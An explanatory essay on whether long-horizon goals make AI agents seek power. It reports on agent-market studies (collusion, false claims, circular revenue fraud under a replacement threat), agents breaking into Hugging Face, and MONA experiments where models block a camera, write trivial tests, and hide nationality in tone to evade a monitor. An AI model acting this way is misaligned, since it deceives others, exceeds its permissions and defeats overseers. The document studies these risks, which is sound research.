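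Most false claims were about things the agent said it had already done, such as paying a rival. The agent could check its payments in its bank records, and in 73% of the false payment claims it had looked at those records within the previous simulated day. It could still have misread them or lost track of what it had done, so it is hard to tell from a false statement alone whether the agent was dishonest or confused.

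However, agents were more likely than usual to keep promises they made to rivals as part of shady deals. They kept 57% of the promises to send money or goods in flagged emails, compared with 32% of those in ordinary emails.

The share of emails flagged ranged from 3.5% to 38.1% across models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate and was also the judge, so it doesn't appear to have graded its own emails leniently. Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 mostly proposed explicit collusion, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mixed collusion with false claims and manipulation. The ranking is unreliable because some models sent as few as 21 emails. Rates varied much more between models from the same company than between company averages.

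Models that made more money when running a business alone were neither more nor less likely to misbehave. That is mildly reassuring, since the argument for takeover risk depends on agents becoming more capable. But the comparison covers only 12 models, none of which is close to being able to seize power.

### Why misconduct fell during the year

An agent was more likely to misbehave towards a rival that had recently misbehaved towards it. If at least one of the rival's last five emails contained misconduct, the odds that the agent's reply did too were 65% higher. For an email with an average chance of misconduct, the chance would go from about one in eight to one in five. Agents with little stock also misbehaved more, although this link was weaker with the other two judges.

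Misconduct became less common over time, which is the result most relevant to goal horizons. The odds of misconduct fell by about 10% every 30 simulated days, to roughly a quarter of their starting level by the end of the year. Li and colleagues had expected the opposite, because agents tend to become less coherent over long runs and people playing a repeated game often betray each other when they know it is about to end.

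One explanation is that the incentive to seek an advantage weakens as a deadline approaches, as in the payoff model. A price-fixing deal can raise profits for eleven months if it is made in January, but for only a few weeks if it is made in December.

Li and colleagues consider a similar explanation but can't separate it from others. Agents might test their rivals early and then settle into a routine. Badly behaved agents might also have gone bankrupt sooner, although this can't explain the whole decline, because individual agents misbehaved less as the year went on.

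Varying the length of the contest would help show why misbehavior declines. If the approaching deadline causes the decline, agents in the twelfth month of a two-year contest should misbehave more than agents in the last month of a one-year contest. If the agents are just settling into a routine, both groups should misbehave about equally.

### A sales target and a willing partner

In *CoffeeBench*, Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues (2026) had agents run six firms in a simulated coffee trade: two farms, two roasters and two shops. Eight models took turns running one of the roasters for 90 simulated days, with instructions to maximise its net income. The researchers saw no misconduct. None of the eight models traded with the rival roaster or sent it a message.

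This seems to conflict with the results from Vending-Bench Arena, where agents with a similar objective often proposed collusion. But the models in CoffeeBench were mostly newer, and the market was different. The two teams also looked for different things. Li and colleagues checked every email between agents for false statements, whereas Sugiura and colleagues mainly looked for schemes between rival firms.

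Sugiura and colleagues then put both roasters under pressure by setting each a target of $20,000 in revenue over 30 days, more than any model had made in that time without a target. They told each agent that it would be replaced if it missed the target, that only revenue mattered, and that it could decide how to earn that revenue.

GPT-6 Astra, which ran one of the roasters, responded by proposing circular trades, in which each firm would sell coffee to the other at an inflated price so that both could record the revenue. In one run, each sold the other 30 kilograms at $1,000 a kilogram, about 60 times the market price, and recorded $30,000 in revenue.

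The scheme needed a partner, so the result depended on which model ran the other roaster. Sugiura and colleagues also tried a target of $8,000 in net income. Circular trades could raise net income too, as long as the accounts valued the overpriced coffee at its purchase price. The table shows how many of three runs included a circular trade at an inflated price.

| Model running the other roaster | Revenue target | Net-income target | Net-income target, stock revalued at market prices |
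|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the same targets but refused the trades every time, objecting that they had no economic substance. In one run where both roasters accepted the scheme, an agent turned away genuine orders from the shops because filling them would have used up its overpriced coffee. Revaluing the stock at the end made such trades rare, but the two Astra agents then tried to influence the market prices used in the revaluation.

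Adding one sentence to the instructions stopped the inflated trades in all three runs. A warning that an auditor would review every transaction worked, and so did a statement that booking revenue this way was fraud and not permitted. The agents sold real coffee below cost instead. Their average revenue fell to about $17,000, so they tended to miss the target, even though the instructions still included a threat to replace them.

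The three clean runs are a hopeful sign, because an agent determined to hit its target by any means would have looked for another trick. But they are weak evidence. Even if the agents still cheated in half of all runs, three in a row would be clean one time in eight. An agent that responds to the threat of an audit may also only be trying to avoid getting caught, which Christiano worries is what punishment will teach.

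### A real shop in an office

In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a real shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025, while staff from Andon Labs restocked the shelves. The agent's main instructions were to make a profit and not run out of money, and the part Anthropic published gave no end date. At least as worded, the objective was more open-ended than the one-year contest in Vending-Bench Arena.

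The agent was far too generous to make money. It turned down $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and gave one away. After an employee questioned its discounts, it announced it would end them, but brought them back within days. An agent that wanted profit in Soares's sense would have stuck to that aim when customers pushed back.

Some of the agent's conduct would have been alarming in a human manager. It told customers to send money to an account it had invented, and described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. When a real employee corrected it, it threatened to find another company to restock the shop. It also claimed it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. These episodes look much more like confusion than a plan to make money for itself.

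In the second phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5 ran a shop. Anthropic gave the model better tools, required it to check prices and delivery times before making offers, and added another agent as chief executive. The business expanded to New York and London and had far fewer loss-making weeks.

The agents still gave in too easily. The AI chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. During a vote on the chief executive's name, employees persuaded the AI shopkeeper that one of them had been elected chief executive, and the people running the project had to retake control. An agent seeking power would not have let an employee take over the company as a prank.

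The agents also came close to breaking the law. They were ready to fix a price for onions to be delivered months later, which a 1958 US law forbids, but cancelled the deal when an employee told them so. They offered another employee work as a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that they knew the rules and decided to ignore them.

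Anthropic suspects that training the agents to be helpful made them act like a friend who wants to be nice. If so, habits from training influenced their behaviour more than the instruction to seek profit did.

The same model can behave very differently in another setting. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran the office shop for part of the second phase, but in Vending-Bench Arena it sent rivals false claims, manipulative messages and proposals to collude. It may treat human customers better than competing agents, or competition may have made it behave worse. Anthropic didn't check every message for deception, so its agents may have misled people more often than the company reported.

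### Unauthorised access on bounded assignments

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. This was more serious than anything in these business tests because the agents broke into a real company. They were working on a bounded assignment rather than running a company for a year.

An agent can benefit from access it shouldn't have even if it doesn't care about next year. Suppose getting into a forbidden system takes two hours, succeeds 90% of the time and would let the agent work 50% faster. Suppose also that the agent has no objection to breaking the rules and that if it fails, it loses only the rest of its work. By the formula for the gain from seeking power, the attempt is then worthwhile for any assignment longer than about 7.7 hours, so a one-day deadline wouldn't discourage it.

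This makes it less likely that short assignments alone will keep agents within their permissions. It is much weaker evidence that the agents wanted power for later, because the access would also help an agent that cared only about finishing its current task. A better sign of a longer-term goal would be an agent that kept or hid its access after the assignment was over and no longer required it.

### What a simulated year can reveal

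An AI agent can complete a simulated year in a matter of hours. Agents in Vending-Bench Arena used their tools about 5.7 times per simulated day, or roughly 2,100 times in a full year. If each use took ten seconds, the year would take about six hours to run.

Even those hours may not be one continuous job for the agent. *AHABench* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes a vending business modelled on Vending-Bench. Each decision in this business is a fresh request to the model, containing the instructions, the current state of the business and up to eight summaries of recent events. An agent could complete the year by making sensible short-term decisions, without ever following a plan longer than a few days.

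An agent's instructions are also weak evidence of what training has made it care about, since a model trained only on short tasks can still be given a year-long objective. If it then proposes price-fixing, it may be following the instruction too eagerly or copying how businesspeople behave in its training text. Neither explanation requires the agent to have a lasting goal of its own, and in both cases the misconduct might stop once someone gave it a different job.

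Misconduct for profit is also very different from a takeover attempt. An agent that fixes the price of crisps is trying to make more money under the existing rules of the market, and it still depends on customers, suppliers and the people who run the simulation. Human cartels fix prices without trying to overthrow governments. But the studies show that agents will sometimes deceive others or break important norms when this serves an objective and nobody has told them not to. That makes it harder to rely on moral inhibitions to prevent a takeover.

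### An experiment that varies only the horizon

None of these studies tests whether longer objectives make agents behave worse, which would require keeping the model and the task the same and changing only how far ahead the objective extends. Li and colleagues studied contests of a single length. Sugiura and colleagues used runs of 90 days without a target and 30 days with one. The misconduct appeared in the shorter runs, but pressure to meet the target is the obvious explanation. Chen and colleagues shortened CEO-Bench from 500 days to 50, but they compared the agents' earnings, not their behavior.

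A better experiment could put the same model in the same market and tell separate groups of agents that their scores would depend on profit after 30 days, 90 days or a year. A fourth group would get no end date. All four groups should have the same tools, rivals and starting money, and any targets should be equally hard to reach. Researchers should compare the agents' behavior only over the first 30 days, because an agent that runs for a year has more chances to misbehave.

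The most informative part would be a forbidden option whose benefits arrive late. For example, the agent might find a way to control a rival's prices, which its instructions forbid, but doing so would cost money now and bring in nothing for 40 days. An agent whose objective covers only the next 30 days has no reason to do this, while one whose objective covers a year does. Researchers could add a second forbidden option that brings in money within two days, which should tempt every group about equally. If agents with longer objectives took only the delayed option more often, they would be responding to the longer horizon. If they took both more often, long assignments might be making them more willing to break rules in general.

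Another useful comparison would be between agents given Sugiura and colleagues' threat of replacement and otherwise identical agents not given it. An agent that cares only about the first 30 days should not mind losing the job afterwards. If the threatened agents cheated more, this would be some evidence that they cared about keeping the role, although they might only have taken the threat as a sign of how much the target mattered.

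Three runs per group would be far too few. Researchers would need about 200 runs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in forbidden behaviour from 10% of runs to 20%. A 90-day run of CoffeeBench costs $124 on average in model fees, so a 30-day run might cost around $41. Four groups of 200 runs would then cost about $33,000, which an AI company and many research groups could afford.

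In *Project Deal*, Anthropic ran four separate versions of a market in which AI agents bought and sold goods for people without asking them to approve each deal. Two of the versions used Claude Opus 4.5 for every agent. The same approach would work for comparing objectives that run for different lengths of time.

This experiment would test the effect of instructions. To also test the effect of training, researchers could take one group of agents trained on rewards up to 30 simulated days away and another trained on rewards up to 300 days away, then give half of each group a 30-day objective and the other half a 300-day one. If the agents' behaviour depended on their instructions regardless of their training, a buyer could limit an agent's ambitions by giving it an end date. If agents trained on 300 days still took the delayed option when given a 30-day objective, an end date would offer little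 protection.

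## Getting long-run results without giving AI long-run goals

An end date in an agent's instructions may not change the goals it learned in training. A developer who wants more assurance could try to train a myopic AI, which cares only about its next step, and leave people to make sure that the steps produce a useful long-run result.

### A billion dollars, one step at a time

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith imagines an AI that could help a woman make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, without sharing her goal. She has no idea how to do it, so the AI proposes a plan and a next step, and she rates them. After carrying out the step, she comes back for another. The AI is clever enough to find a plan that would work and to adapt it when something goes wrong, but it cares only about her rating of its latest proposal and isn't powerful enough to take control of the ratings.

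If she can tell good steps from bad ones, the AI's best way to get a high rating is to propose a good step. A year of good steps could make her a billion dollars, even though the AI never cared about the money. Carlsmith suggests thinking of the AI as a succession of separate agents, each of which cares only about its own rating, so the agent that works in March gains nothing from power that arrives in April.

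The method assumes that people can recognise good steps that they couldn't have devised. They often can. A lawyer can check that a deal is legal even if she would never have thought of it. Barak and Edelman's human chief executive relied on the same ability when AI advisers explained their strategies.

Someone might object that such a good plan requires superhuman planning toward a distant result, which is what makes AI dangerous. Carlsmith accepts that the AI plans for the distant result, but the AI does so only in ways that earn a good rating now. If the woman decided in June that half a billion was enough, the AI would have no reason of its own to resist.

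### Where this can go wrong

Some steps are too hard to judge. Carlsmith mentions the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's suggestion that AI safety might require building controllable nanotechnology. People might be unable even to check an AI's work on that. But Carlsmith points out that an AI that can win approval for plans that don't work will produce plans that look good and fail, rather than plans designed to bring about an AI takeover. That is an advantage over an agent with its own long-run goal. It is less comforting if the user can't tell which plans are ethical, because a plan that works could still do serious harm.

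A small chance of misjudging each step also adds up. If the woman rates one step a week and has a 1% chance each time of approving a ruinous one, she has a 41% chance of approving at least one over the year.

Developers may also lack enough control over an AI's goals to make it care only about ratings. Rewarding steps that seem likely to make the woman rich could teach an AI to want her to be rich. The same problem could arise when a judge rates a company's long-run plans.

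Even if the AI is myopic, someone could make it part of a long-run agent. A short program could repeatedly prompt it for the next step and carry that step out, with no person involved. Carlsmith agrees that this is a danger, but he distinguishes it from the danger of an AI that wants power for itself. Many powerful tools are harmful in the wrong hands, including AIs that do exactly what their users ask. The distinction helps in deciding whom to guard against, but a business has a reason to write such a program, since waiting for a person's approval can turn hours of work into weeks.

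An AI that a person has to guide step by step might perform worse than one trained to pursue the result directly. Carlsmith considers the guided AI quite a bit safer, but he thinks people may well train the other kind anyway.

### Ratings for steps can still reward long schemes

The woman's ratings are process-based feedback, since she judges each step without waiting to see its results. Developers already have a commercial reason to use feedback on individual steps, because when a single reward comes much later, it is hard to tell which steps led to it. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes feedback on individual steps as central to training agents for long tasks.

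But feedback on each step doesn't make an agent myopic. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the ratings over the whole episode, so an agent can benefit from a step that earns nothing now but makes later steps look better than they are. For example, an employee who writes her own performance targets in January might set easy ones to get excellent reviews for the rest of the year.

*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) examines when rewarding steps produces the same behaviour as rewarding outcomes. It proves that an agent maximising its total ratings is sure to choose the best actions for the final outcome only if every worse action earns a lower total. Developers want ratings to match the outcome in this way when it is easy to measure correctly, as in chess. But when an agent can fake the outcome, ratings that match it perfectly will also reward faking it.

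### How MONA works

A team at Google DeepMind developed a method that rewards steps without adding up later ratings. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call it "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In its simplest form it works like this:

1. The agent takes one step, such as writing a set of tests for a program.
2. An overseer, which can be a person or an AI, rates how useful the step looks for the rest of the task, without waiting to see what happens.
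3. Training adjusts the agent's weights using this rating and any reward the step earned immediately. It ignores everything that happens later.
4. The agent takes its next step, and training treats it as a separate task.

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours actions with a higher return, which counts later rewards as well as the immediate one, rₜ. MONA replaces all the later rewards with the overseer's approval of the current step, Aₜ:

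rₜ + Aₜ

The overseer can consider effects years ahead when deciding on Aₜ, but the agent can't raise its reward for the current step by arranging better ratings for later steps.

#### Blocking the camera

Farquhar and colleagues tested this in a small grid world where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera is pointed at the hole, and the game ends when the camera detects a box going in. The agent earns 1 point for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 points per move. It can cheat by pushing a box in front of the camera, which lets it put two boxes in the hole.

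If the honest solution takes 10 moves and the cheat takes 25, the honest solution scores 0.90 and the cheat scores 1.75, so ordinary reinforcement learning favours blocking the camera. Under MONA, the move that blocks the camera loses the agent 0.01 points and brings no immediate reward. An overseer who expects the agent to push one box into the hole sees no use for that move, so doesn't approve it.

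*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports results from data that the DeepMind team released. With ordinary training, a neural network cheated 91.5% of the time and did the task as intended 7.7% of the time. With MONA, it never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. The DeepMind team also found that training with MONA could get an agent that already cheated to stop.

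#### Easy tests and coded messages

The other two experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, on tasks with only two steps. In one, the model wrote ten tests for a program and then wrote the program. An AI judge rated whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem well. The reward for the program depended on how many of those tests it passed.

With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, followed by a poor program that passed them. Its measured score was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, its measured score was lower, but its programs were better. Both methods used the same ratings, so the improvement came from not rewarding the model for writing tests that its program could easily pass.

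In the other experiment, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten version to decide whether to approve the loan. Farquhar and colleagues had invented the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

The model with ordinary training learned to pass on the information without the monitor detecting it. It described an English applicant's finances more negatively than a Welsh applicant's identical finances, then used the tone of its summary to make the decision. When the researchers swapped the nationalities on the applications, its accuracy fell sharply. Swapping them made no difference to the model trained with MONA, which scored about as well as possible without knowing the applicant's nationality.

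In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality instead of penalising it. The model trained in the ordinary way still hid the information in its tone. The researchers think it was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training. A developer therefore can't assume that a model will reason openly just because training doesn't penalise it for doing so.

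### Why the overseer can't wait for results

A company using MONA might want to base its approval on what happens after each step, since this would make the ratings more accurate. Farquhar and colleagues tried something similar with the loan task. They gave each summary to a fixed copy of the model instead of a judge, and rewarded the summary according to how good the copy's loan decision was. The agent again hid the applicant's nationality in the summary's tone, because this helped the copy make the rewarded decision.

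The overseer must therefore judge in advance whether a step looks sensible. A developer training the profit agent this way couldn't use the company's real profit in December, or a simulator accurate enough to reproduce it. Asking a more powerful predictor is also risky. For example, traders in a prediction market might notice hidden information in a loan summary and correctly forecast a high reward, without telling the overseer that the agent was cheating.

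This restriction helps in Christiano's example, where a company keeps discovering old tampering and training against it. An overseer who never revises a rating in light of later events gives the agent no reason to care what people will find out in six weeks. When the company discovers tampering, it would have to change how it rates future steps rather than penalize old ones retroactively.

Farquhar and colleagues describe another case where MONA could help. Suppose a profit-seeking agent starts sending fraudulent emails that install ransomware, and a scanner catches the malicious code. If the developer uses ordinary training against the scanner, the agent might learn to compress the code so the scanner misses it. Under MONA, compressing the code earns no extra approval unless the overseer can see a good reason for it.

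### What MONA costs

The overseer can only approve of strategies that make sense to it. In a 2016 match of the board game Go, the AI system AlphaGo made a move that looked like a mistake to leading players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would make such moves difficult, if not impossible, to learn. A business could miss excellent strategies for the same reason.

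An agent trained with MONA can still outperform the people who guide it. Suppose the overseer's approval accurately reflects how well an expert would do after each possible step. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent that always picks the step with the highest approval will do at least as well as the expert. It can do better because it considers every available step, while the expert may miss some.

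Accurate approval is the difficult part. Heath replaced the ideal overseer in the camera game with simple models that predicted whether an action was part of intended behaviour or cheating. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, and Heath notes that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. This run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so longer training might have produced a better agent or brought the cheating back.

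MONA also doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step. In the programming task, for instance, the model could write a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. An agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current step. Each step therefore needs to be small enough for the overseer to understand and too small to do unacceptable damage. This could severely limit a very capable AI, which might do a lot of damage with a single email.

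More fundamentally, MONA may not produce short-term goals. It removes one reason for an agent to scheme across several steps, but Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model could still do so for reasons that didn't come from this training. The overseer's approval also favours steps that help with a distant result, so an agent might learn to care about that result. The experiments measured whether agents cheated, not how far into the future their goals extended.

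Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems. They think developers can still detect and fix most reward hacking, and that MONA isn't yet worth the loss in performance. They developed it for AIs whose strategies people can no longer understand.

### An AI that predicts and doesn't act

A more radical option is to build an AI that doesn't pursue results at all. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains observations and estimates probabilities. The system would have no lasting goals and would take no actions except answering questions.

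The woman who wants a billion dollars could ask the system how likely a plan is to succeed by the end of next year, and how likely it is to break the law. She could also use the system to check another AI's proposals and block those that seem too dangerous. The system could consider events decades away without preferring any of them.

MONA rewards an agent for winning an overseer's approval, which gives it a reason to influence the overseer. Scientist AI is meant to remove this incentive. In Bengio, Richardson and colleagues' *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), the system learns from a fixed set of data, and the consequences of its answers never affect its training. The paper argues that a predictor would have to make many coordinated errors to cause serious harm deliberately. Few possible predictors would make those errors, and training would not directly reward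 making them.

The paper proves that the risk is small if several assumptions about training hold. It doesn't yet offer a complete design. For example, the system has to distinguish facts from claims people have made, and the paper lists the requirements for this but gives no algorithm. The argument also doesn't cover honest mistakes or people who misuse the system.

Someone could turn Scientist AI, like the AI that proposes steps, into an agent. Bengio and colleagues warn that a program might repeatedly query it about what an agent would do to achieve a goal, then carry out the answers. They say technical safeguards would not be enough without laws and international agreements.

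### Proposals to limit long-term planning by law

In 2024, Michael Cohen, Bengio and three colleagues proposed such a law in *Science*. It would forbid developers to build sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents", defined as systems designed to prefer whichever plan they expect to serve a goal better over a long period. It would also tightly control the resources needed to build them. Cohen and his colleagues favour a ban over safety tests because a capable agent might recognise a test and behave well until it was over.

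The definition would clearly cover an AI trained to maximise a company's profit over ten years. Whether it would cover the AI that helps make a billion dollars is less clear, because that AI compares year-long plans, but only to get a good rating today. Banning such an AI would take away one of the safer ways to get long-run results, while allowing it would let a developer claim that almost any planner cared only about its ratings.

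Two proposals from 2025 use other measures. Takayuki Osogami argued for regulating agents by how autonomously they operate, as shown by the sequences of actions they take. Seán Boddy and Joshua Joseph proposed measuring an agent's "agency", which includes how independently it operates and how persistently it holds its goals. They suggested estimating agency from activity inside the model and setting limits on it.

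No AI law in force appears to limit how far into the future an AI's goals can extend. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and California's law on frontier models applies above 10²⁶. The EU act also lists a model's autonomy among the factors regulators can consider. None of these criteria would distinguish large models with short-term goals from those with long-term goals.

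### How a regulator could measure a goal horizon

A regulator can't observe how far into the future an AI's goals extend, so it would have to rely on indirect evidence. Each kind of evidence could fail to reveal a dangerous agent.

| Evidence | How to check it | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| End date in the agent's instructions | Read the instructions | Goals from training that continue after that date |
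| Time an agent works without review | Inspect its activity logs | An agent that people review every hour but that cares about the next fifty years |
| Longest delay between an action and a reward that depends on it | Audit the training records | An AI trained on quick judgements of ten-year plans |
| Willingness to give up results now for better ones later | Offer the agent such choices | An agent that recognises the test and hides its preference |
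| Signs of lasting goals inside the model | Examine its internal activity | Goals that researchers don't yet know how to detect |

The delay before a reward would probably be the easiest to regulate, because developers control it and can keep records of it. A law might ban rewards that depend on anything that happens more than 30 days after an action. But it would have to specify whether those days are measured in computing time or simulated time. If a simulator could run a year of business in four days, a limit of 30 days of computing time would allow rewards for results more than seven simulated years away.

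An AI's goals could still extend past the limit, so regulators could combine such a law with tests of what the trained agent chooses. They would also have to shorten the limit if AIs became able to take over faster.

### Whether companies would stay below a limit

Companies might voluntarily give their AIs goals with slightly shorter time horizons than the longest feasible. The main flaw in this strategy, as a commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay pointed out, is that a company that cared only about profit might do much the same thing, because shorter horizons would be easier to train. If the longest feasible horizon kept growing, the supposedly cautious companies would lengthen their AIs' horizons too.

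Suppose the longest feasible horizon is one week and doubles every year, reaching 64 weeks after six years. A company that always stayed at half the limit would reach 64 weeks after seven years, so its caution would delay the danger by only one year.

The commenter preferred to pick a long task and try to do it with AIs trained only on much shorter ones. For example, a laboratory might take a year-long research project and see whether people could direct AIs trained only on one-day tasks to complete it. This would show how much performance is lost by training on shorter tasks, and with each improvement, developers would give up less by avoiding training on long ones. The commenter expected resistance because AI researchers like to train a system directly on the final result, which has often worked very well.

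Barak thought that training horizons might stop growing even if no one deliberately limited them. As the horizon grows, training directly on the final result requires more special techniques, useful data becomes scarcer, and the gains may shrink. The most economical horizon could then remain far shorter than the one an AI would need to plan a takeover. This fits the difficulties of training on a year's profit, but it assumes that developers won't find cheaper methods, such as better simulators.

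Even a modest advantage could make long-run AIs popular. The commenter imagined that if the advantage were only equivalent to having 50% more computing power, almost everyone might use them, although people with short-term AIs could still compete. The commenter also thought that short horizons could become normal if researchers, governments and the public agreed that longer ones were more dangerous.

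#### A less cautious developer

The same 2026 argument that reinforcement learning will erode imitation also includes two scenarios in which competition makes one laboratory's restraint ineffective. In both, the leading laboratory avoids training on long tasks. In the first, another laboratory does train on them, uses the resulting AIs to speed up its own research and takes the lead. In the second, the leader stays ahead and advises the government on how to stop its rivals, but the government adopts weak rules and another developer builds the dangerous AI.

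How quickly a rival catches up depends on how much restraint slows the leading laboratory. If the laboratory is a year ahead and restraint makes it progress 20% more slowly than its rival, it will keep its lead for five years. If restraint makes it progress half as fast as its rival, the lead will last two years. A rival whose AIs keep speeding up its research would catch up sooner. Better versions of methods such as MONA could therefore make the lead last longer, even if they never matched ordinary training.

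If this argument is right, a leading laboratory could give up some of its lead to build less dangerous AIs, while governments slow its rivals. It could then use those AIs for alignment research before anyone builds agents that strongly pursue long-run outcomes.

AI companies could agree to reward their AIs in training only for results within a set period. But the leading companies don't disclose the length of their longest training episodes, so a company that kept to the limit couldn't tell whether its rivals did too. Outside auditors with access to training records could check this without publishing the companies' methods.
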